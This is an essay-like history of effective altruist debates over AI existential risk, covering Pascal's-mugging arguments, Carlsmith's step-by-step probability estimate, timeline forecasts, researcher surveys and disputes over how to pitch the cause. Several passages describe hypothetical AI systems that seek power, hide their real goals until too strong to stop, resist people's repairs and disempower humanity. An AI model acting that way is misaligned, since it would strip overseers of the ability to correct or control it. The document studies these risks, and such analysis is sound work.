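At least one supporter based his case on a much higher probability. In a conversation recorded the year before (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a machine that can match people at nearly any mental task.) Karnofsky had compared the institute's work to designing Facebook before anyone had built a computer. Tallinn replied that he felt like someone with a terminal disease, for whom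 doing nothing was much worse than trying something too early. He was arguing from likelihood and appealing to personal survival, the pitch that Alexander would recommend eleven years later.

### What Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser said in 2014

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky (2014) recorded a long conversation about existential risk that January, and the transcript shows that they agreed on a lot. By then, Karnofsky was advising Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, on where to give.

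Muehlhauser suggested that they differed over how much anyone can work out about the future, and Karnofsky agreed that this was the main difference. He thought the other two were much more confident than he was. They also disagreed about the stakes. Karnofsky called the estimates of future lives guesswork and doubted that value grows in proportion to the number of people. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with dirt on it. Cleaning off the dirt, like relieving suffering today, clearly makes it better. Making the painting bigger might also make it better, but he suspected that the benefit levels off, so that a vast happy civilisation might be worth only three times as much as a happy civilisation of seven billion. On that view the mugging fails without any dispute over probability, because even 10<sup>52</sup> lives would not be valuable enough to make up for a tiny chance of saving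 them.

Yudkowsky thought the stakes really were that large. He valued creating a life somewhat less than saving one, but not ten times less. He also considered it common sense that most of the value that will ever exist lies around other stars, since there are so many of them.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky were much closer on arguments from tiny probabilities. Karnofsky recalled that when he criticised MIRI, its supporters would answer "yeah, but if there's even a chance…", and the conversation always ended there. Muehlhauser agreed that these supporters were not random enthusiasts. He had found a donor who gave to MIRI because of a rough calculation in a 2009 talk. The speaker no longer considered that calculation robust. Karnofsky also objected to people who have no idea whether something will happen and conclude that they must give it at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. Yudkowsky said he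 had tried to explain what was wrong with that reasoning, and had asked one supporter to stop "telling people about these low probability arguments". Yudkowsky did not need such arguments, because he thought of the danger from AI as a "mainline, greater than 50 percent chunk of probability".

Yudkowsky was unwilling to ignore small probabilities, though. In his example, a lottery ticket pays its buyer a dollar but has a one in 100,000 chance of costing somebody else a million dollars. On average, each ticket does $10 of harm for a dollar of gain. If everyone dismissed chances of one in 100,000, everyone would buy the tickets, and society would be much poorer.

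Karnofsky replied that he treated robust probabilities differently from speculative ones. The ticket's odds were known, so he thought they should count in full. But he didn't think a wild guess about the far future should override a view that seems equally plausible merely because "the made-up number in it is bigger". He preferred to give such views closer to equal weight and put some resources behind each.

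Yudkowsky thought this hard to defend. It breaks the standard axioms of rational choice, and a donor to the local symphony could use it to resist GiveWell's case for deworming children, just as Karnofsky was using it to resist the case from future lives. Karnofsky accepted the parallel and admitted that he could not fully formalise the difference. He relied on the judgment that there is far more data about poverty in Africa than about the colonisation of space. That judgment is reasonable, but careful people could disagree about how much evidence is enough.

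They also discussed *Astronomical Waste*, because Karnofsky said people kept sending him to Bostrom's paper as if it settled the matter. The paper does not address how much money and attention existential risk already receives, so in his view it could not show where the next donation should go. Yudkowsky reread it over lunch and found nothing incorrect, but he could see why they would all now wish for a caveat, since the paper does not show that charities devoted to existential risk are the best way to reduce it.

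Yudkowsky asked whether they disagreed because they pictured AI differently, and Karnofsky said that was possible. Karnofsky thought AGI was "overwhelmingly likely to end up being a good thing". He still called existential risks "a great opportunity" for a donor, because so few people were funding the work, and he expected to fund some of it himself.

### The 2015 conference and the article in Vox

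People were still making the argument that MIRI's leaders had disowned eighteen months earlier. EA Global met at Google's offices in Mountain View, California, from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Matthews had written favourably about effective altruism and thought of it mainly as a movement for bed nets and better treatment of farm animals, but he found most people there talking about AI. He reported in Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015) that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" by comparison.

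Matthews wrote that the common response to his doubts was that even a tiny chance of reducing AI risk outweighs global poverty, because 10<sup>52</sup> people might one day exist. He answered with the example of the wizard, and added that he did not believe anyone could tell how much a donation reduces the risk. Giving $1,000 to MIRI might lower the probability that AI kills everyone by 10<sup>−17</sup>, which would save 10<sup>35</sup> lives in expectation. But if the true figure has dozens more zeroes after the decimal point, the donation would save practically nobody.

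The two objections are separate. The wizard example shows that multiplying tiny odds by huge rewards can lead to absurd choices. The second objection applies even to people who accept those choices, because they still need a number that nobody knows.

Matthews also complained that computer science graduates had persuaded one another that the best way to save the world was computer science research. He worried that this research might hasten the disaster it was meant to prevent.

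Alexander replied to the second objection in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes*. He read Matthews's smaller number as 10<sup>−66</sup> and tried to imagine an event that unlikely. In his example, a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the sky, a meteorite hits him, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. Meanwhile, a presidential election between Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders ends in a tie, and the researcher wins the Powerball lottery for the second week running. Alexander put the chance of all this at 10<sup>−65</sup>, ten times the chance Matthews had given a donation of doing any good. He argued that people who make up probabilities should at least check them against events they can picture, and he thought Bostrom's argument would still hold with any figure that passed this test.

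The comparison is a good reason not to assign odds of 10<sup>−66</sup> casually, but if no claim ever deserves odds that low, the arithmetic always favors giving $10 to a wizard who promises 10<sup>80</sup> lives. Alexander himself did not follow the arithmetic all the way. He gave less than a third of his donations to existential risk charities and admitted that he could not justify the limit.

Alexander also wrote in 2015 that the AI risk movement "neither depends on [the argument Matthews had attacked] nor uses it very often". He said that existential risk was not the most useful public face for effective altruism, and that everyone, including Yudkowsky, agreed. He was already thinking about how the subject sounded to outsiders seven years before he suggested a blunter message.

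Ryan Carey gave a different reply in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. He noted that Matthews had credited Pascal's mugging to Bostrom, but Yudkowsky had invented it, as an unsolved puzzle rather than as advice, and MIRI had rejected the reasoning years earlier. Carey then argued that the case for AI risk did not need that reasoning, because the probabilities were not small. In surveys, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050. Matthews had questioned whether such AI was possible and whether intelligence would give it power over people. Carey thought these doubts were grounds for uncertainty, which should move an estimate towards 50% rather than zero.

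This does not fully answer Matthews's objection. He had asked how much a $1,000 donation would lower the risk, and the donation might achieve nothing even if the chance of catastrophe were 50%.

Carey made a better argument with an example from Robert Wiblin, a speaker at the conference. A volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between one chance in 100,000 and one in ten million of changing the result, yet nobody calls campaigning a mugging. Thousands of volunteers together can plausibly decide an election, so each contributes a small part of a realistic chance. The same is true of a donor to AI safety if the research as a whole has a fair chance of preventing a fairly likely disaster. Thousands of people paying the wizard, however, would still have almost no chance of saving anyone. The defence works only if the danger and the research are both credible, and one commenter on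 Carey's post was not yet convinced that anyone had a realistic chance of changing the outcome.

Another commenter, who had attended the conference, confirmed that people there "definitely used this reasoning" and pointed out that Matthews had attributed it to attendees, never to MIRI. Both sides were right about the facts, since MIRI's leaders had rejected the argument by 2012 and people who supported the same cause were still repeating it in 2015. Someone also suggested in a comment that people should probably stop using the argument if it annoyed even those at EA Global.

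### Open Philanthropy's 2016 case

Karnofsky had meanwhile been changing his mind about AI for reasons unrelated to how many future lives were at stake. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled that in 2012 he took AI experts' silence as a sign that they had strong counterarguments to MIRI but had not bothered to publish them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues were uninterested or afraid of appearing unserious, and had no particular reason for dismissing the risk.

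The reception of *Superintelligence* surprised Karnofsky most. He had skimmed the book before publication, thought it made much the same case as MIRI, and would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell agreed that the problem of giving machines the right goals was real. Karnofsky had suspected that experts had an unstated objection based on the distinction between tools and agents, but critics did not raise it, and reports from a conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that no such objection existed. Progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn rewards, also made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. During 2015 he also came to expect transformative AI sooner.

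He remained unpersuaded by the argument from astronomical stakes. He later described himself on his blog, Cold Takes, as "conflicted" about whether allowing a new person to live a good life is worth as much as preventing a death.

In the 2016 post that made AI a major priority, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". The two figures relate to his earlier exchange with Yudkowsky about which probabilities to trust. Karnofsky believed the higher figure, and apparently thought the lower one, which was still not tiny, would hold up under much more doubt about his reasoning.

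The 10% is the chance that the technology arrives. Karnofsky gave no number for the chance that it causes a catastrophe. He expected the consequences of AI to be good on the whole, but he worried about accidents with misaligned systems and about misuse by authoritarians or terrorists. If, for illustration, the technology had a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe once it arrived, the risk over the 20 years would be at least 1%.

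Karnofsky did not claim that catastrophe was probable, so strictly speaking this was not yet the likelihood argument of 2023. He also wrote that Open Philanthropy worked within "an expected-value framework" and was interested in unlikely events with very large effects. But his case depended on likelihood in a way that the one Matthews heard at EA Global did not. Without counting future lives, Karnofsky compared AI with the other causes that Open Philanthropy could support, such as reforms to American policy. He judged that AI's higher stakes more than made up for the 90% chance that it would not matter within 20 years. If he had put the chance that it would matter at 0.001% instead of 10%, the comparison could easily have gone the other way. That difference would hardly affect the conclusion of an argument that multiplies the probability by 10<sup>52</sup> future lives.

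A sceptic could therefore challenge Open Philanthropy by disputing its forecast. Karnofsky invited this and asked 35 AI and machine learning researchers to talk with him, making a particular effort to find critics. He spoke to 25 and met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, although a few prominent researchers he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk. Someone relying on the argument from tiny probabilities would have no reason to hold such conversations, because no plausible answer would change the argument's conclusion.

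### What Matthews took back in 2026

Matthews (2026), in *The AI people have been right a lot*, wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". By then he had left journalism to work for Coefficient Giving, the renamed Open Philanthropy. He said he had been wrong to dismiss the possibility that a technology that did not yet exist would quickly become hugely important. Some of the people he met at the 2015 conference had built their careers on that possibility. Chris Olah went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell became responsible for the personality of its AI, Claude.

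Matthews blamed two habits of thought. The first, which Karnofsky had described ten years earlier, was assuming that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be reacting to it. The second was distrusting anything that sounded like futurism. In 2015 Matthews could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people required too many imaginative leaps for him.

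He carefully limited his concession. He did not think his error was failing to adopt other people's exact assessment of AI's dangers, on which they disagreed with one another in 2015 and still do. He also did not withdraw, or even mention, his objection to multiplying tiny odds by 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

His evidence supports the narrower admission. He pointed out that a 2024 report by Leopold Aschenbrenner had projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and that the actual total was on track to reach $650–700 billion. He also praised two forecasters from the same community whose main mistake about 2025 was underestimating AI companies' revenue. Forecasts like these are good evidence that the community understood how fast AI would develop and how much it would matter economically, but much weaker evidence about the probability of catastrophe. They don't support the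 claim, which people had made to Matthews, that even a tiny chance was enough, because those people could have made the same argument if AI had stopped improving in 2015.

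## Where the probability estimates came from

People who argue from astronomical stakes can leave the probability of catastrophe vague, but those who argue from likelihood need a number. Nobody can get one by counting past cases, because AI has never caused a catastrophe on this scale. Some people have instead split the risk into steps and judged the probability of each, while others have polled large groups of researchers or forecasters. There are also separate estimates of when the technology will arrive. All these estimates drew on one another, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it may seem.

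### Splitting the risk into steps

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at 10%, far above his 3% for engineered pandemics and 0.1% for nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that the figure has two parts. Ord gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2120, and an existential catastrophe a 20% chance if it did:

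*50% × 20% = 10%*

Ord took the first figure from his reading of expert opinion. The second was his own judgment, which is hard to challenge because a single number covers everything that might happen after human-level AI arrives.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, gave critics a much more detailed argument to examine. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, and that can make and carry out plans and understand what they could do with more power. Carlsmith worried that these systems would try to take power from people because it would help them reach their goals. Unlike a melted-down nuclear reactor, they might also resist people's efforts to repair the damage.

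Carlsmith set his deadline at 2070 so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. For a catastrophe to happen by then, six claims have to be true. He estimated the probability of each claim assuming that the earlier ones were true, so he could multiply the probabilities.

| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier claims | Running product |
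|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building safe ones is much harder than building unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
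| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40% figures lower the total most. For the first, developers need only a system that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many of the problems in advance, though he thought it would be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. The second reflects the chance that people could still contain the problem after a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six Hurricane Katrinas and far short of the end of human control.

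Carlsmith told readers to treat these numbers as very tentative. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic inputs, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah estimated the probability of each step without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got a total of 3%, which he later raised to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. Their agreement is only mildly reassuring, since both work in the same small field. Carlsmith pointed out that the people he talked to most about AI risk were his friends and colleagues, most of whom were in the field because they were already worried.

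In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the steps. Shorter timelines alone do not easily explain the change, because even certainty that the technology would arrive by 2070 would have raised his original estimate only to about 8%. He had probably also become more pessimistic about some of the later steps.

### Whether multiplying steps biases the result

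Yudkowsky has warned of a "multiple-stage fallacy" in estimates like Carlsmith's. People hesitate to give any claim a probability close to 100%, so each extra step pulls the combined probability down. If six steps each have a true probability of 90%, their combined probability is 53%, but someone who cautiously says 80% for each step gets 26%.

People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If Carlsmith's first four claims are true, companies have released power-seeking systems that have already done a trillion dollars of damage. In that case, humanity has handled AI worse than most people would have predicted, which is a reason to expect it to handle the next stage badly too.

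Carlsmith discussed both problems and added a third, that catastrophe could happen even if one of his claims were false. For example, someone without a strong incentive might still build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity. He replied that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, because it hides how many things have to go wrong. He made the same point in the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also redid the estimate with three steps instead of six and got 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 5% again. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he was used to his original numbers and had tried to keep all the versions consistent.

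*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a more basic objection. Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, and the reviewer thinks this framing leads readers to estimates that are too low. The reviewer would rather ask what has to go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had a similar complaint.

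The choice of list can matter more than any single probability. If safety requires six things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, the probability of safety is 53% and the risk is 47%. With this list, reluctance to say "99%" raises the estimate of risk instead of lowering it. Carlsmith's list suits someone who expects ordinary engineering, regulation and self-interest to keep AI safe unless several of them fail, while a list of things that must go right suits someone who thinks people must solve a series of hard problems before a deadline.

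### Estimating when the technology will arrive

Carlsmith's 65% for the first step drew on forecasting work at Open Philanthropy. The best-known piece was a draft report his colleague Ajeya Cotra released in September 2020. Cotra used biology as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, then estimated when someone could afford it.

Her "biological anchors" varied widely. The lowest was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up, which comes to 10<sup>24</sup> operations (10<sup>15</sup> a second for 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, or about 30 years). The highest was all the computation done by animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she put at about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Her other estimates fell between these and were for training a neural network about as powerful as the brain with the methods of 2020. Cotra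 weighted each anchor by how plausible she found it, then projected how quickly algorithms would improve, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. She arrived at a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052.

The highest and lowest anchors differ by a factor of 10<sup>17</sup>, so the dates depend heavily on the weights Cotra gave them. They also depend on the assumption that computing power is the main obstacle. Algorithms have already improved faster than she projected. She expected improvements to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years, but researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models the halving took about eight months. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median forecast earlier, to around 2040.

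Karnofsky brought the conclusions of Cotra's long technical draft to a wider audience in 2021 with "The Most Important Century", a series of posts on his blog. He considered her results alongside expert surveys and other forecasting methods, and concluded that transformative AI had a better than 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060, and about a two-in-three chance by 2100.

The series combined the two arguments for working on AI risk. Karnofsky still wrote about a civilisation that might spread across the galaxy, much as Bostrom had. But he told readers that AI might soon automate scientific research, so the decisions shaping that civilisation could be made in their lifetimes. This forecast made the distant future urgent, and it gave people who cared little about that future a reason to pay attention.

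Cotra's report and Karnofsky's forecast estimate when transformative AI might arrive, but a likelihood argument also needs the chance that it causes a catastrophe, which neither gives. A reader could multiply Karnofsky's two-in-three chance of arrival by Ord's 20% and get a risk of about 13% this century, but the 20% is one philosopher's judgment.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Polling people who build AI was one way to avoid relying on a few worried specialists. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 responses in 2016 (a 21% response rate) and just over 700 in 2022 (17%). For the 2023 survey, it invited researchers from six venues instead of two and received 2,778 responses (15%). According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions stayed nearly identical, which makes the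 results easier to compare over time.

In 2016 AI Impacts asked how likely it was that human-level machine intelligence would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5%. In 2022 and 2023 it asked more directly about the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the median was again 5%. The mean in 2023 was 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave much higher figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the 2023 respondents, depending on the question, put at least a 10% chance on an outcome as bad as extinction.

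The answers also depended on the wording in ways that are hard to defend. AI Impacts asked some respondents a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Every such disaster would also count under the general question, so estimates for the narrower one should have been no higher. But its median was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question. Grace and colleagues found the same pattern in 2023 as in 2022. One likely reason is that specifying a cause makes the disaster easier to imagine.

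The forecasts of dates had a similar problem. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, they gave even odds by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not come decades after the first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) counts this gap of about 69 years among the main weaknesses of such surveys. Cotra had noticed that wording had implausibly large effects on the 2016 survey's results, and Shulman and Thornley repeated her warning when they used the 2022 results.

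Even the date of 2047 depends partly on how analysts processed the survey answers. Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts then have to use their judgment to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

Critics also worried about the 85% of people who had not replied. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had ignored the survey and would have given lower figures. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across different groups of researchers and found most of them similar. That makes a badly skewed sample less likely, but the opinions of people who never answered remain unknown. The estimates could also be too low, if researchers with high hopes for AI were keener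 to take part.

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024, with 1,580 respondents, and published the results in 2026. Its headline describes researchers' view of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on the reasons for the disagreement. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme. Respondents tended to see future AI either as a tool that people can switch off or as an agent that may develop drives of its own. Those who saw it as a tool were less concerned and less familiar with ideas such as instrumental convergence. Field suggests that explaining these ideas would help, but the survey can't show that, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about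 safety.

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers gave language models the general AI Impacts question word for word. The models' answer of about 10% adds little independent evidence, since such models learn from text that includes people's published estimates.

### The forecasting tournament

AI researchers' knowledge of how AI works does not make them good at predicting its effects on the world. In the second half of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to compare 80 experts in AI and other risks with 89 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting political and economic events. Participants made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams, with prizes for accuracy and for persuasive explanations.

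The debates did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. Leaving out the most extreme 5% at each end and a few people who answered zero, individual estimates of the probability of extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

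The superforecasters may have been right to distrust dramatic predictions, since most turn out to be wrong. But they had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record on human extinction. The experts had thought about AI for longer, but many had chosen their careers because they were worried about the danger. The two groups were paid to argue for months, but their arguments did not show which of these biases mattered more.

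The 0.38%, 5% and 10% estimates describe different events, so they aren't directly comparable. The tournament's extinction question did not count a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, while the AI Impacts question did. Carlsmith counted only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI before 2070. Ord's estimate covers the century to 2120, and the general AI Impacts question had no deadline.

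Personal estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman collected several that AI researchers gave in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown. Someone who expects governments to act could accept Williams's figure and still think the overall risk was much lower.

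### How forecasts of AI progress have held up

Forecasts of AI progress, unlike forecasts of catastrophe, can be scored before it is too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with the results. Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and had argued in 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, while the leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it.

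He forecast faster progress than most people did, but still underestimated it. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The researchers in the December 2024 AI Impacts survey were further off on mathematics. Their median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

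Earlier forecasts had also underestimated AI progress. Shulman and Thornley describe a contest in which forecasters predicted in August 2021 how well AI would do on four benchmarks. By the following June, the results on two of them were outside the combined forecast's 90% confidence interval. AI reached the gold-medal standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

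People who relied on slow timelines to dismiss AI risk have therefore lost much of their case. In Ord's calculation, if human-level AI is certain to arrive this century, the first factor doubles from 50% to 100%, and the risk rises from 10% to 20%. The risk can go higher only if the second factor, the chance that the arrival goes badly, also rises. Faster progress may raise that chance by leaving less time for safety research, but mathematics benchmarks don't measure it.

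The early results from the tournament support this distinction. The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants who had predicted the short-term questions more accurately were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction. Forecasters also did not underestimate everything. Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by late 2026.

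### From a sudden jump to gradual progress

The reasons for expecting a catastrophe changed while people were making these estimates. In 2019 Tom Adamczewski, who had worked on the question at the Future of Humanity Institute, argued that the case in *Superintelligence* depended on a sudden jump in capability. A jump would leave little time to correct mistakes, let one AI system gain a decisive lead over all the others, and make it easier for a system to hide its real goals until it was too strong to stop. If capability grows gradually, weaker systems should try the same deception first and get caught.

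By 2019 some researchers were arguing that AI was dangerous without assuming a sudden jump in its capabilities. In the best-known version, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, imagined companies and governments handing more and more decisions to AI systems trained to meet measurable targets, such as profits or reported crime. The systems meet the targets but increasingly fail to deliver what people actually want, until nobody can take back control. Other writers worried less about misalignment than about misuse, or about AI making war between great powers more likely. Adamczewski thought these newer arguments were less detailed than Bostrom's, that the dangers in some of them were rarely existential, and that it was often unclear which argument had persuaded any particular person.

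Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the same institute, raised several doubts about the older arguments in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He saw no clear reason to expect the sudden jump. He also noted that early writers had stressed how hard it is to write down human preferences exactly, but that machine learning systems were already learning behaviour nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces.

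Garfinkel also objected to inferring danger from the fact that most possible goals would be dangerous in a powerful AI. Most possible ways of building an aeroplane leave at least one window open, he argued, but engineers build planes with the windows closed. The danger depends on how developers choose among the possibilities. This is a good objection to treating an AI's goals as a random draw. However, it is reassuring only if developers can tell a safe goal from a dangerous one, and critics of current training methods doubt that they can.

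Garfinkel found the newer arguments more plausible, but said many of them amounted to "a couple of blog posts written in the past year". If the whole case had rested on those, he would not have felt comfortable urging people to change careers or donate millions of dollars. He still supported further growth in AI safety, partly because so few people worked on it.

A conclusion that stays the same while the reasons for it change can be a sign of rationalisation. Carlsmith accepted that some of the arguments had shifted, but denied that the central idea had. He said that for him and others he knew, the central idea had always been that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful and might have reasons to disempower people if their goals were wrong. He did not consider a sudden jump essential to this idea. His report partly answered Garfinkel's complaint by setting out a gradual version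 of the argument at length, nine months after the interview appeared.

The probability estimates offer a rough test of who was right. If the jump had strengthened the argument, people who stopped assuming the jump should have become less confident of disaster, and their figures are lower on the whole. Yudkowsky, who expected very rapid progress, had put the risk above 50%, whereas Carlsmith's first estimate was 5%, partly because he expected warning signs and a chance to respond. Removing the jump therefore seems to have weakened the case without destroying it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, advise readers to treat the arguments as attempts to show that catastrophe is plausible, not that it is proven or very likely. Arguments of that strength can support the claim that AI may well cause a catastrophe, but not the claim that it almost certainly will.

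The idea of a sudden jump has since returned in a different form, because AI systems now do a growing share of AI research and could speed up the development of their successors. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, who disagreed about whether this would lead to runaway improvement. Christiano has become more worried about the timing. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Much of the hope in the gradual scenario came from people having years to notice and correct failures.

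## Whether the near-term case works without future generations

By 2022 effective altruists had several estimates that put the existential risk from AI at between 1% and 10%. Some concluded that the case for reducing a risk this large doesn't depend on moral philosophy, and that advocates should stop opening with arguments about future generations. A risk of that size is enough to alarm people, but whether reducing it is the best use of an extra dollar depends on how much that dollar would lower the risk, and nobody had good evidence about that.

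### The proposal to stop leading with longtermism

In February 2022, Neel Nanda argued in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"* that two claims could support most of what effective altruists wanted to say. The first was that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and the second was that a pandemic has at least a 0.1% chance of doing so.

Nanda, a safety researcher who had just joined Anthropic, was very sceptical of total utilitarianism, gave more weight to people alive now than to distant generations, and did not really think of himself as a longtermist. He thought these disagreements with his colleagues made almost no difference to what he should work on. Yet he often saw introductory courses and talks tell newcomers that future people matter as much as present ones. He wrote that the claims about AI already sound weird and that newcomers are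 right to doubt them, so each extra premise gives them another reason to reject the argument.

The 1% was a minimum, and Nanda's own estimate was 10–20%. He also thought people could accept the argument without a theory of expected value, since everyone already expects bridges and planes to fail far less than once in a thousand times.

Alexander made much the same proposal in April, in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, and then apologised to Nanda for accidentally plagiarising him. He asked when a longtermist and a "thoughtful short-termist" would choose differently. In his example, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives, so someone who counts only present people has no reason to prefer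 either, while a longtermist would much prefer the chance to prevent the war. But Alexander had to invent a guaranteed way to lift a billion people out of poverty to make the options equal, and he thought such conflicts would rarely come up in practice.

He also expected the blunter message to start more useful arguments, because sceptics would ask whether people really are likely to die soon instead of whether anyone can influence the year 30,000. He made an exception for philosophers, who he thought should say so if longtermism motivates them.

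Both men were writing while longtermism was becoming more prominent. Alexander's examples were the Long-Term Future Fund, the new FTX Future Fund and MacAskill's forthcoming book. The book, *What We Owe the Future*, came out that August and set off what the journalist Matthew Yglesias called a surge of media coverage (*What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, Slow Boring). The public was therefore hearing more about future generations while some insiders were advising one another to talk about them less, so the shift to near-term arguments was not steady.

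Yglesias read the book and agreed with Nanda. He imagined a bed net charity that discovers a new malaria parasite likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetimes of people now alive. The charity would have to persuade people that the parasite exists, but they would not need to accept the worldview that had led it to study malaria. In his view, the prediction about AI is controversial, but adding that people should try hard to prevent the disaster does not make it more controversial.

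### MacAskill's reply

MacAskill replied to Alexander while the first reviews of his book were appearing. He wanted advocates to promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he leaned towards longtermism because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He favoured its weaker form, which makes future generations *a* key priority. He also cited tests of how the public reacts to each term.

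His main argument was that it is risky to promote a means instead of the goal. Campaigners who tell people to eat less meat for their health may find that they switch from beef to chicken, which does nothing for an animal welfare campaign. MacAskill saw three ways for a campaign about near-term danger to go wrong in the same manner:

- AI progress might slow for a decade. People who had joined out of fear for their own lives would drift off to other things, and those who had warned them would get a bad reputation.
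- People who care only about the present generation might decide that the benefits of AI, which could include a kind of digital immortality, outweigh a small risk of misalignment. They would then try to speed AI up.
- Advocates might neglect dangers that kill nobody, such as someone using well-behaved AI to lock in bad values for good. MacAskill thought much of the future's expected value was at risk in this way.

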